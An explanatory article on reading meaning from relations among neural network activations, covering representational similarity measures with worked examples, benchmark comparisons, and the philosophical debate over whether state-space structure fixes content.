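# Reading meaning from relations among a neural network's activations

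## What it means to read meaning from relations among activations

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and usually passes the sum through another simple function, such as one that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The units are arranged in layers. An input layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, one or more layers of hidden units process it, and an output layer gives the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that because all the units do roughly the same calculation, what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing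 the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error.

This procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any hidden unit. When a photograph of a dog enters a trained network, a hidden layer of 500 units produces a list of 500 unlabeled numbers, called the layer's activation vector for that input. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture this vector, as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A layer with *n* units therefore has an *n*-dimensional space, called its representation space. The distance between two points in this space, as on a flat page, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each axis.

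*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes a network's activations as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. An interpreter can read down a column to see what one unit responds to. This works if the network has one unit per concept, but often it does not. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, represented vowels and consonants with two characteristic patterns of activity, each spread over all the hidden units, rather than with a separate unit for each. Researchers still dispute how much single neurons mean by themselves, but a relational reading does not depend on the answer, because it compares rows.

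### A toy case

Take two small networks that both tell dogs, cats and cars apart. Network A has a hidden layer of two units and network B has one of three. For one picture of each kind, the layers produce these activation vectors:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 2) |
| car | (4, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |

The vectors in A and B differ in length, so no vector in A equals one in B. Looking for matching units helps an interpreter only a little more. B's first unit stays at zero, and its third is always one higher than A's first. The second units of A and B do match, since both respond only to the cat, but this depends on how B's axes happen to be oriented. Rotating B's three points together about the origin generally removes the match.

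The rotation does not change the distances. In A, the dog is 1 from the cat and 3 from the car, and the cat is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, from the car. The distances in B are the same. Someone who had only the distances could not tell the networks apart, but could see that in each network, the dog is near the cat and the car is far from both.

According to the relational idea, this arrangement carries the content. If the vector (1, 0) means *dog*, it does so because of its position relative to the vectors for cats, cars and the network's other possible inputs, not because of its 1 or its 0. The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of content on this idea. Nicholas Shea's 2007 version, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, located content in the relations between clusters of activation patterns.

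Neuroscientists use the same notion. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, define a representational geometry by all the pairwise dissimilarities among a set of activity patterns, and note that populations of quite differently tuned neurons can share the same geometry. The geometry leaves out which neuron does what, and whether a few neurons or many carry a piece of information. But it lets researchers compare systems as different as a brain area and a network layer, which have no units in common, by comparing the distances within one to the distances within the other. Methods such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) quantify such comparisons.

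### Similarity without resemblance

The idea is older than today's networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the inner state for a square need not be square, but should be more similar to the state for a rectangle than to the state for an unrelated sensation, such as a taste. They called this second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves structure, and here it means that similarities among inner states match similarities among the things they represent. For centuries the standard account had been that an inner state is about a cat because it shares something of the cat's form, which can't be literally true because nothing in the brain looks like a cat.

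Their evidence came from people who judged, pair by pair, how alike fifteen US states are in shape. The judgments gave nearly the same arrangement of states whether people saw the outlines or only imagined them, and the arrangement could be explained by the states' actual shapes. A system can mirror relations loosely, by preserving only which thing is nearest to which, or strictly, by preserving the rank order of every distance. A strict match is much less likely to occur by chance.

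Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the relational idea to language models, which learn by predicting text. Critics had objected that such a model cannot have meanings, because nothing connects its words with objects. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference, the link between a word and the object it picks out, matters less to meaning than the critics suppose. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as a barcode, and it would still be a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this connection its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one can find out what a model means "only by examination of how its internal states relate to each other", and not from its architecture or training data.

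They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents their reply alongside a rival one from Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that a model may inherit reference from the community that wrote its training text, much as people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having had contact with it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, part of what a state is about depends on the history of words, which a table of distances does not contain.

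All of this concerns relations among activation vectors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) addresses the separate question of how a single vector might encode a relation, such as "the duck is on the capybara" as opposed to the reverse.

### Three questions in one reading

Suppose someone measures the distances between activations in network A and reports that the network represents dogs and cats as alike and cars as different. This conclusion depends on the answers to three questions: which relations are facts about the network, which point stands for which item, and which domain the whole structure is about.

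The distances may not be facts about the network, because they can change while every output stays the same. If we multiply the activation of A's second unit by ten and divide every weight leading out of it by ten, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. But the vectors are now (1, 0) for the dog, (1, 10) for the cat and (4, 0) for the car. The dog is 10 from the cat and only 3 from the car, so an interpreter who saw the network in this form would report that it groups dogs with cars. Researchers disagree about how to treat such cases. Klabunde and colleagues describe one camp that wants a similarity measure to ignore every invertible linear change, because a linear layer directly afterwards could undo it. Opponents answer that these changes affect training, and that such a measure counts far too many representations as the same.

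If we keep the original distances but hide the labels, we have three anonymous points separated by distances of 1, 3 and 3.16. Anyone who knows that dogs look more like cats than like cars can pick out the car. Telling the dog from the cat is harder, because it depends on whether a dog is very slightly more car-like than a cat. If we move the car to (4, 0.5), even this clue disappears, because both animals are then about 3.04 from the car and swapping them changes no distance. Such a swap is a symmetry of the structure, and no measurement of the structure's internal relations can distinguish the points it exchanges.

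Richer structures tend to have fewer symmetries, so relations may be enough to tell their parts apart. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, notes that the same string of bits can be a JPEG image or an MP3 file, depending on the decoder, and asks whether internal relations could make a decoder unnecessary. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output units, and tried to work out which unit stood for which digit from the similarities among the units' incoming weights. (These are relations among weights, not activations, but the problem has the same form.) With only two units, the matching did no better than chance, as expected, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. With all ten, it identified every unit in networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training,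 but only 38 per cent in networks trained without it. The successful matching needed a reference pattern, which Lässig averaged from five networks with known labels, so it still depended on labels from other networks.

The remaining question is what the structure as a whole is about. If a shop is 1 kilometre north of a house and a station is 3 kilometres east of the house, the shop and the station are 3.16 kilometres apart. These three places fit network A as exactly as the animals and the car do. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves a pattern of relations in this way, and Williams stresses how easy such mappings are to find. A theory that relied on them alone would give states "radically indeterminate" contents.

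The relations among a network's activations can match the structure of more than one domain, and it is hard to tell which domain they represent when the domains are correlated. In some language models, the activation vectors for colour words stand to one another somewhat as the colours do. This structure may be about colours. But people may also use the words for similar colours in similar sentences, in which case the structure could equally be about how the words are used. Williams raises the general worry that a correspondence with one structure may be a by-product of a correspondence with another, and that the other may explain what the model does. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which means using it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

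### Underdetermination and why it matters

When several readings fit all the evidence equally well, the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Relations among activations, such as distances, can likewise rule out many readings and still fit more than one, so they can be informative even when they don't determine which reading is correct.

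More evidence can resolve some underdetermination. If the dog and the cat are equally far from the car, a picture of a wolf may break the tie. But if a unit is stretched by ten, no test of the network's outputs will distinguish the stretched version from the original. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available ways of interacting with a model. It gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Whether a reading is underdetermined thus depends on what kind of evidence one allows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists underdetermination and noisy measurement as separate ways for an interpretation to fail. Repeating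 a measurement reduces noise, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same result.

Suppose the requests that a chatbot refuses form a cluster in one of its representation spaces. The cluster might stand for harmful requests or for requests worded like the harmful ones in the test set. Both readings fit the test set equally well, but only the first covers a new harmful request phrased in innocent language, which is where a developer would want to rely on the reading. Joshi and colleagues, who also use refusal as their example, argue that if a layer's activations predict refusal, one can decode refusal from that layer, but this does not yet show that the layer computes it. Duede (2023) goes further in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, arguing that many interpretability methods assume a richer kind of representation than anyone has established, and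 that people may therefore come to trust a model's reliability without justification.

Researchers have studied the three questions using different kinds of evidence. Philosophers argue over whether structure could fix content even in principle, and mathematicians prove which relations a network's behaviour determines. Some experimenters deliberately build networks in which geometry and function diverge, while others compare ordinary trained models to see whether they arrive at the same relations. Some researchers hide the labels and try to match the points of two representation spaces using only the distances within each space. Others compare a model's structure with the relations among colours, places or dates, and some of them then change the activations to test whether the network uses the match.

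## How relational structure is measured and compared

To compare the relations inside two networks, a researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records the activation vectors, computes the distances between the vectors within each network, and checks how well the two sets of distances agree. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed this procedure for relating brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Because the procedure compares distances, the researcher does not have to match a model's units with neurons. *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

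### From inputs to a matrix

The researcher first chooses inputs. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used 50 photographs from each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Other researchers compare whole categories by averaging the activation vectors of all the items in each category into a single point.

The researcher next chooses a layer, often the last hidden one, and in a language model also chooses a token position. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate activation vector for every token, so a sentence has no single vector. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used the vector that the model passes to its final classifier. This vector belongs to a special marker token in the language models BERT and ALBERT, and to the last token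 of the text in SmolLM2. They also tried averaging over all the tokens. Many layers in image networks similarly produce activations for each region of the picture, and Wu and colleagues averaged over the regions.

Researchers then choose how to measure the distance between activation vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so their lengths don't affect it. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of activations. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for extracting activations, offers all three. These measures can give very different results. If the vector for a cat is (1, 0) and the vector for a car is (4, 0), the Euclidean distance is 3, but the cosine distance is 0 because both vectors point the same way.

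The distances fill the dissimilarity matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each input. Its diagonal holds zeros and its upper half mirrors its lower half, so *n* inputs give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate distances, or 4,950 for a hundred inputs. Some methods start instead from the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of vectors (the sum of their unit-by-unit products). If K(a, b) is the inner product of the vectors for inputs a and b, the squared Euclidean distance between those vectors is K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b). *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this identity to prove that RSA with Euclidean distances depends only on the two Gram matrices.

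### Five scores for one pair of networks

Take a new pair of networks, A and B, each with a hidden layer of two units. A's activation vectors are (0, 0) for a dog, (1, 0) for a cat, (4, 0) for a car and (4, 2) for a bus. B's are the same except that its second unit is three times as active, which moves the bus to (4, 6). Later weights can undo the tripling, so A and B may still produce identical outputs. These are the six distances in each network, with their ranks from smallest to largest:

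| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| car–bus | 2.00 | 2 | 6.00 | 4 |
| cat–car | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 2 |
| cat–bus | 3.61 | 4 | 6.71 | 5 |
| dog–car | 4.00 | 5 | 4.00 | 3 |
| dog–bus | 4.47 | 6 | 7.21 | 6 |

RSA correlates the two columns of distances. The usual choice is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks. If D is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *m* is the number of pairs, then, when there are no ties,

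RSA = 1 − 6ΣD² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).

The rank differences are 0, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 10, so the RSA score is 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71. Squaring every distance in B would not change this score, because it preserves their order. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the distances gives 0.65.

Linear CKA compares Gram matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks, though statisticians had described an equivalent quantity, the RV coefficient, in 1976. The researcher first centres the activations by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs, which turns A's dog into (−2.25, −0.5). If K and L are the Gram matrices of the centred vectors in A and B,

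CKA = ΣKL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²),

where each sum runs over all the entries of the matrices. For A and B this is 366.06 / √(196.06 × 1112.06), or 0.78. The entry for the car and the bus changes sign. It is 2.31 in A, which is positive because the car and the bus lie in broadly the same direction from the centre, and −3.69 in B.

The formulas for RSA and CKA look different, but Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Centring the rows and columns of a table of squared distances gives the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2, and the cosine between two tables centred this way is CKA. Replacing distances with ranks breaks the equivalence, which is why the two scores differ here.

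Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. If X and Y are the tables of activations, with a row for each input, and *u* and *v* are the weights, the first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = max corr(X*u*, Y*v*).

The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common score is the average of all the correlations. B's first unit equals A's first unit, and B's second is always three times A's, so both correlations are 1 and so is the score. Any other invertible linear change to B would also give a score of 1.

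However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that no invertible linear map can change can't distinguish between representations with at least as many units as there are inputs, as long as the activations are not redundant. In the example, adding a third unit to each network would almost always raise CCA to 1.0, whatever the networks had learned. They also argue that how much activations vary along a direction is informative. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on the directions along which their activations vary most, but CCA gives these directions no more weight than directions along which they barely vary.

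Procrustes distance comes from physically fitting one set of points onto the other. After centring, the researcher looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings A's points as close as possible to B's, and measures what is left over:

distance = min ‖XQ − Y‖,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Before any rotation, the mismatch between A and B is 3.46. The best rotation, of about 18 degrees, reduces it only to 3.13. Since 3.13 is a distance, zero would mean a perfect match. It also depends on the overall size of the activations, so many researchers first scale both sets of points to the same size. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that Procrustes distance is a true metric: it is symmetric, and the distance from one network to another is never longer than the route through a third. This lets a researcher place many networks on a common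 map and cluster them.

Neighbour overlap uses the least information. For each input *i*, it takes the set N(*i*) of its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many they share:

overlap = average over *i* of |N(*i*) in A ∩ N(*i*) in B| / *k*.

With *k* = 1, the dog and the cat are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, and the bus's nearest neighbour is the car in both. The car's nearest neighbour is the bus in A but the cat in B. Three of the four inputs keep the same neighbour, so the overlap is 0.75. With *k* = 2 it rises to 0.875, and with *k* = 3 it must be 1, because every input then has all the others as neighbours. A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two sets, which gives lower scores for partial matches.

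The table below collects the scores. "Yes" means that the change at the top of the column leaves the score as it was.

| Measure | A against B | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any order-preserving change of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 0.71 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | yes | yes | no | no |
| CCA (average correlation) | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
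| Procrustes distance | 3.13 (0 is a match) | yes | only if rescaled first | no | no |
| Neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | 0.75 | yes | yes | no | yes |

The row for RSA depends on which distance is used. The 2008 paper used correlation distance, according to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. With this distance, a rotation can change the score, because it subtracts each vector's average over the units, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

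All five scores are correct. The CCA score means that any linear readout of A's layer could be rebuilt from B's. The neighbour overlap captures the change in the car's neighbour from the bus to the cat, and RSA captures the drop of the car and the bus from the second-closest pair to the fourth. A researcher who regards the tripling as just a change of units will want the CCA score, while one who thinks that distances affect what the network does next will want neighbour overlap and RSA. Choosing a measure therefore involves taking a position on which relations are facts about the network.

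A high score on one measure sometimes guarantees a high score on another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when linear CKA is close to 1, the Procrustes mismatch must be small if scale is free to vary, and a linear map must predict one network's activations well from the other's. But good linear prediction does not guarantee a high CKA. For example, a linear map predicts B from A perfectly, yet their CKA is 0.78. Alex Williams similarly argues that good prediction means one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a good geometric score means both organise the information in the same way. Prediction can also succeed in only one direction.

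### Keeping neighbourhoods and discarding distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, proposed a topological version of RSA because differences among very small distances may be mostly noise and differences among very large ones may not matter much. Once a network can easily tell two inputs apart, moving their representations further apart doesn't help. Topology concerns the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in it.

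Their method sets a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*. Distances up to *l* become 0, distances of *u* or more become 1, and a distance *d* in between becomes (*d* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). If *l* is zero and *u* is the largest distance, all the original relations remain. If the thresholds nearly coincide, the matrix shows little more than who is whose neighbour. With *l* = 1.5 and *u* = 3.5, the matrices of A and B agree on five of the six pairs. The exception is the car and the bus, at 0.25 in A and 1 in B. (Lin and Kriegeskorte set the thresholds as percentiles of each matrix, so that systems with different overall scales remain comparable.)

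A second variant links each point to its neighbours and measures the shortest path through the links. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate it with 40 points along a figure of eight, which has two holes and a shortcut where its strands cross. Pulling the strands slightly apart at the crossing removes the shortcut and leaves one hole. This barely changes the straight-line distances but makes many shortest paths much longer. Other topological measures in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues compare little more than the number of holes.

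Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether applying such thresholds to the distances helps to recognise a brain region. Using scans of 24 people looking at 62 images, they tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person from the average matrices of the others. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, so they could discard more than two thirds of the variation among distances. But topology-sensitive settings did not do significantly better or worse than geometry-sensitive ones. The same was true when they identified the layers of an image network across ten separately trained copies, except that the fuller geometry did better when they added a lot of noise. Settings that kept only the very closest neighbours tended to do worse in both tests.

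The middle range of distances seems to contain most of the information that distinguishes these regions and layers, but discarding the other distances did not improve accuracy. Discarding them can also hide important differences between codes. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of striped patterns at every orientation, which form a ring in many different codes. The topology is the same even if one code separates nearly vertical stripes much more finely than another does. Another weakness is that the shortest path between two inputs depends on which other inputs the researcher included.

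### How often the measures disagree

There are well over 30 similarity measures, according to a review that The Transmitter cites. The ReSi benchmark compares 24 of them on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two arbitrary networks, Klabunde and colleagues built six tests where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In three, they trained groups of networks differently, for instance one group on correct labels and another on random ones, and checked whether a measure rated networks in the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. The fourth checked whether a measure rated distant layers of a network as less similar than adjacent ones. The other two checked whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or outputs.

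The measures perform unevenly on one image network, ResNet-18. A score of 1 in the first two columns below means that the measure separates the groups perfectly. The third column gives the correlation between a measure's similarity scores and the closeness of the layers.

| Measure | Correct or random labels | Amount of image alteration in training | Order of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
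| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| CCA (weighted variant) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Procrustes (rescaled) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

CKA and neighbour overlap are better than RSA at detecting training on random labels, while RSA is best at recovering the order of the layers. The rankings also change with the type of data. Over all the tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and neighbour overlap did best for images. The weighted variant of CCA was nearly useless for ordering the layers of ResNet-18 but ordered those of BERT perfectly.

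Scaling the activations before comparing them also affects the measured similarity. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the activations are first scaled to a common size. For one graph network, the correlation between Procrustes similarity and output similarity was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns, and that two networks that behave identically may still work differently inside. Their benchmark also covers only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order. A raw score does not show how much agreement chance would produce.

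Wu and colleagues used another standard, whether a measure can tell families of networks apart. They compared 35 image models and calculated, for each measure, how far the average similarity within a family exceeded the average similarity between families, in units of the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, soft matching (which pairs up individual units) 3.59, Procrustes 3.03, and unrestricted linear prediction 2.02. The low score for linear prediction is what one would expect if a flexible mapping can smooth over real differences. But the test assumes that families should look different, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may really have converged. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) reports a score of 21.45 after merging several measures into one, nearly five times that of the best single measure. The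 merged measure is good for sorting models, but when two models are similar by this measure, it is harder to say which relations they share.

In other settings the choice of measure makes little difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated an RSA of many brain areas with CKA, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. The overall map of the brain stayed the same, although CKA raised the scores of one higher visual area and lowered those of the early visual areas.

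### Choosing what to compare

All of these measures use inputs that somebody has selected. If we leave the bus out of the worked example, A and B have identical vectors for the three remaining inputs, and every measure gives a perfect match.

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026), Khaous and Wisniewski wanted to measure how much this selection matters in practice, so they needed a domain where the correct arrangement is known independently of any network. They chose vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, give every vowel a position on a plane, and standard signal processing can recover these resonances from a recording. The distances between vowels on this plane formed a reference matrix for each of fifteen languages, which had between 5 and 28 vowel categories.

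Khaous and Wisniewski then used RSA to compare the reference with 27 representations of the same recordings. The median score was 0.90 for pre-trained speech and audio models and 0.85 for simple spectral features, which involve no learning. Untrained networks scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. The small gap between the first two scores matters because researchers would cite a gap like this as evidence that pre-training helps a model capture the structure of vowels.

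RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and all three put the pre-trained models ahead. Much of this agreement came from the untrained networks and the image model, which were easy to rank. Without them, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

Changing which vowels were used had a much larger effect on the size of the gap. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of the English vowels at each of six sizes. Two analysts who each picked five vowels would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, when the gap they were trying to measure was 0.0545. Going from five vowels to 28 changed the average gap by only 0.005. Because random subsets might be unrealistic, Khaous and Wisniewski also restricted the draws to sets as spread out as the vowel systems of real languages. The effect was still twice the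 size of the gap.

Other routine decisions also affected the results. Merging the 28 English categories into twelve raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories make weak models look better. In Polish, the one language where the spectral features were ahead, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Reporting each model at its best layer unfairly favoured models with many layers and accounted for 46 per cent of the reported margin.

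The study's title is too strong if the aim is to rank models. Rankings of the sixteen trained and spectral representations from two random selections of fourteen English vowels had a correlation of 0.84, higher than the 0.64 between RSA and Procrustes rankings on the same language. The choice of vowels affected the ranking more than the choice of measure only when the sets were very small. With five vowels, the correlation was 0.31. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about this many vowels. The figures for different selections come only from English, the one language in the sample with enough vowels to vary the selection widely.

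Changing only the distance used in RSA affected the ranking of languages by score more than the ranking of models. The rankings before and after the change had a correlation of 0.43 for languages and 0.93 for models. A claim that a model represents one language better than another could therefore depend on the choice of distance, which many papers don't report. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing each category compared, because four summary statistics of how well a set of categories covers the vowel space explained only about a tenth of the variation in the results.

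## Philosophical arguments over whether structure fixes content

A similarity score shows how closely two sets of distances agree, but not whether the distances have anything to do with meaning. Paul Churchland argued that they do. In his 1986 theory, state-space semantics, a concept is a position in a representation space, and two concepts are similar in meaning to the extent that their positions are close.

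Churchland illustrated the idea with a space in which each point is a face and each axis stands for a feature that people notice, such as nose width. A drawing can show only three axes, but Churchland thought people probably use at least twenty. With the right axes, faces that people find alike lie close together.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that state-space semantics fits several findings from psychology. For example, people largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one. The theory may also avoid an old problem. Two people rarely share all their beliefs about dogs. To show that they still mean the same thing by "dog", a philosopher has to separate the beliefs that define the word from their other beliefs about dogs, and many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that this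 can be done. If people only need similar meanings to understand each other, small differences in belief may not matter.

### Objections to meaning as closeness

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked the theory from 1992 onwards. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they argue that similarity can't do what philosophers expect meaning to do, such as settle when a sentence is true. For example, "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A theory that links "is dead" to a range of conditions similar to being dead would count the sentence as true while Nixon was still lying comatose on his deathbed, because that condition is quite similar to being dead.

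Similarity of meaning also gets lost when words combine into sentences, because it doesn't carry through a chain of comparisons as sameness of meaning does. "Cat" is similar to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the second sentence is similar to "cat".

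Similarity also doesn't explain well why people act as they do. Someone who wants a diamond won't be content with an imitation, even one made to be as similar as possible. A landscape that contains a tiger may look much like one that doesn't, but an animal's survival depends on treating them differently.

Fodor and Lepore trace these failures to the fact that two things that are merely similar are similar in some respect, and it can matter which. In Churchland's space, the axes are those respects. If one axis measured the weight of a face's owner instead of the width of the nose, the distances would no longer predict which faces people find alike. So Churchland has to explain why certain axes are the right ones. For example, he needs a reason to locate apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, rather than locate red in a space of fruits, since a typical red is the red of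 an apple.

The axes also need meanings. If an axis gets its meaning from its position in some further space, the same question arises about the axes of that space. If it gets its meaning from a causal link, because red things activate the redness axis, then the concept of a dog could get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain its meaning.

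Finally, comparing two people's concepts seems to require that their spaces have the same axes. If one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara, the first person's space has an axis that the second's lacks. State-space semantics doesn't specify how many such differences there can be before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar, so it still faces the old problem of separating meaning from belief, now in geometrical form.

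The objection about truth is weaker than the objections about axes. Fodor and Lepore admit that they are guessing how a similarity-based theory would handle truth, since nobody had worked one out. A relational theorist could hold that every point stands for one property, and use the distances only to determine which one. "Is dead" would then keep its ordinary truth condition. But the theorist would have to show that distances can single out one property. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had given a strong reason to doubt this in 1928, in a debate about physics.

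### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied to the objection about axes by leaving the axes out of the comparison. They reasoned that if closeness carries meaning, two points in different spaces represent the same thing when their distances to the other points in their own spaces match. So they correlated the distances between points in one network with those in the other. This is essentially RSA, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced under that name ten years later.

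Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, repeats a small example from other researchers. A network with one hidden unit represents three things as 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances between pairs of points are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network, and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.91, even though the networks have different numbers of hidden units.

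For a fuller test, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. A spectrophotometer had measured how much light each sample gave off at a series of wavelengths, and they used twelve of these readings. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave the network the twelve readings as numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding turned them into 96 zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five input units. The "sequential" encoding gave the network only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input unit for each digit. The sample's place still carried some information about its colour, because the list was in order of colour.

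They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. The correlations between distances were all above 0.87 for networks trained on the same encoding, and all above 0.8 between networks trained on the real, binary and gaussian encodings. Correlations with networks trained on the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and used all 61 original readings for the real encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks was 0.934 within each of the two encodings, real and sequential. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had found "a robust criterion of content similarity" of the kind that Fodor and Lepore had demanded.

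The evidence is good for networks of different sizes but weaker for networks with different sensory encodings, because three of the four encodings were similar from the start. The distances between samples in the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6. In the second experiment, distances in the hidden layer correlated with those in the input at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks did not merely copy their inputs. But these two encodings were the only pair in that experiment that differed greatly, and the correlation between networks trained on them was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation mostly to shorter training.

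The task also made agreement more likely. All the networks had to give the same five answers, and a hidden layer that separates five groups will usually put members of the same group close together and members of different groups further apart. Two such layers will have correlated distances even if they arrange the five groups differently.

### Whether similar geometry means similar content

Fodor and Lepore's 1999 paper was partly an answer to Laakso and Cottrell's experiment, which Churchland had welcomed as a decisive reply to them. They object that Churchland confuses a semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness or colour, with a neural space, in which each axis measures one neuron's activity. They grant that Laakso and Cottrell may have shown how two creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but they compare this to explaining how a jet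 and a diesel can both be engines. The result would bear on meaning only if similar brain states always had similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore see no argument for that.

They add an example to show that content can change when a space grows. Suppose one person's concepts have only three axes: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person puts rocks in the same place on those three axes, but also has an axis for how alive a thing is, and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. It would be odd to say that the two people have the same concept of a rock.

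This example works against Churchland's suggestion to compare a smaller space with a matching part of a larger one. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, who compared distances across all the hidden units. If someone thinks of rocks as living things, their point for rocks will probably lie closer to their points for animals, and the correlation with other people's distances will fall. But the lower correlation doesn't provide what Fodor and Lepore had asked for, which was a way to tell whether that person means something different by "rock" or means the same thing and disagrees with other people about rocks.

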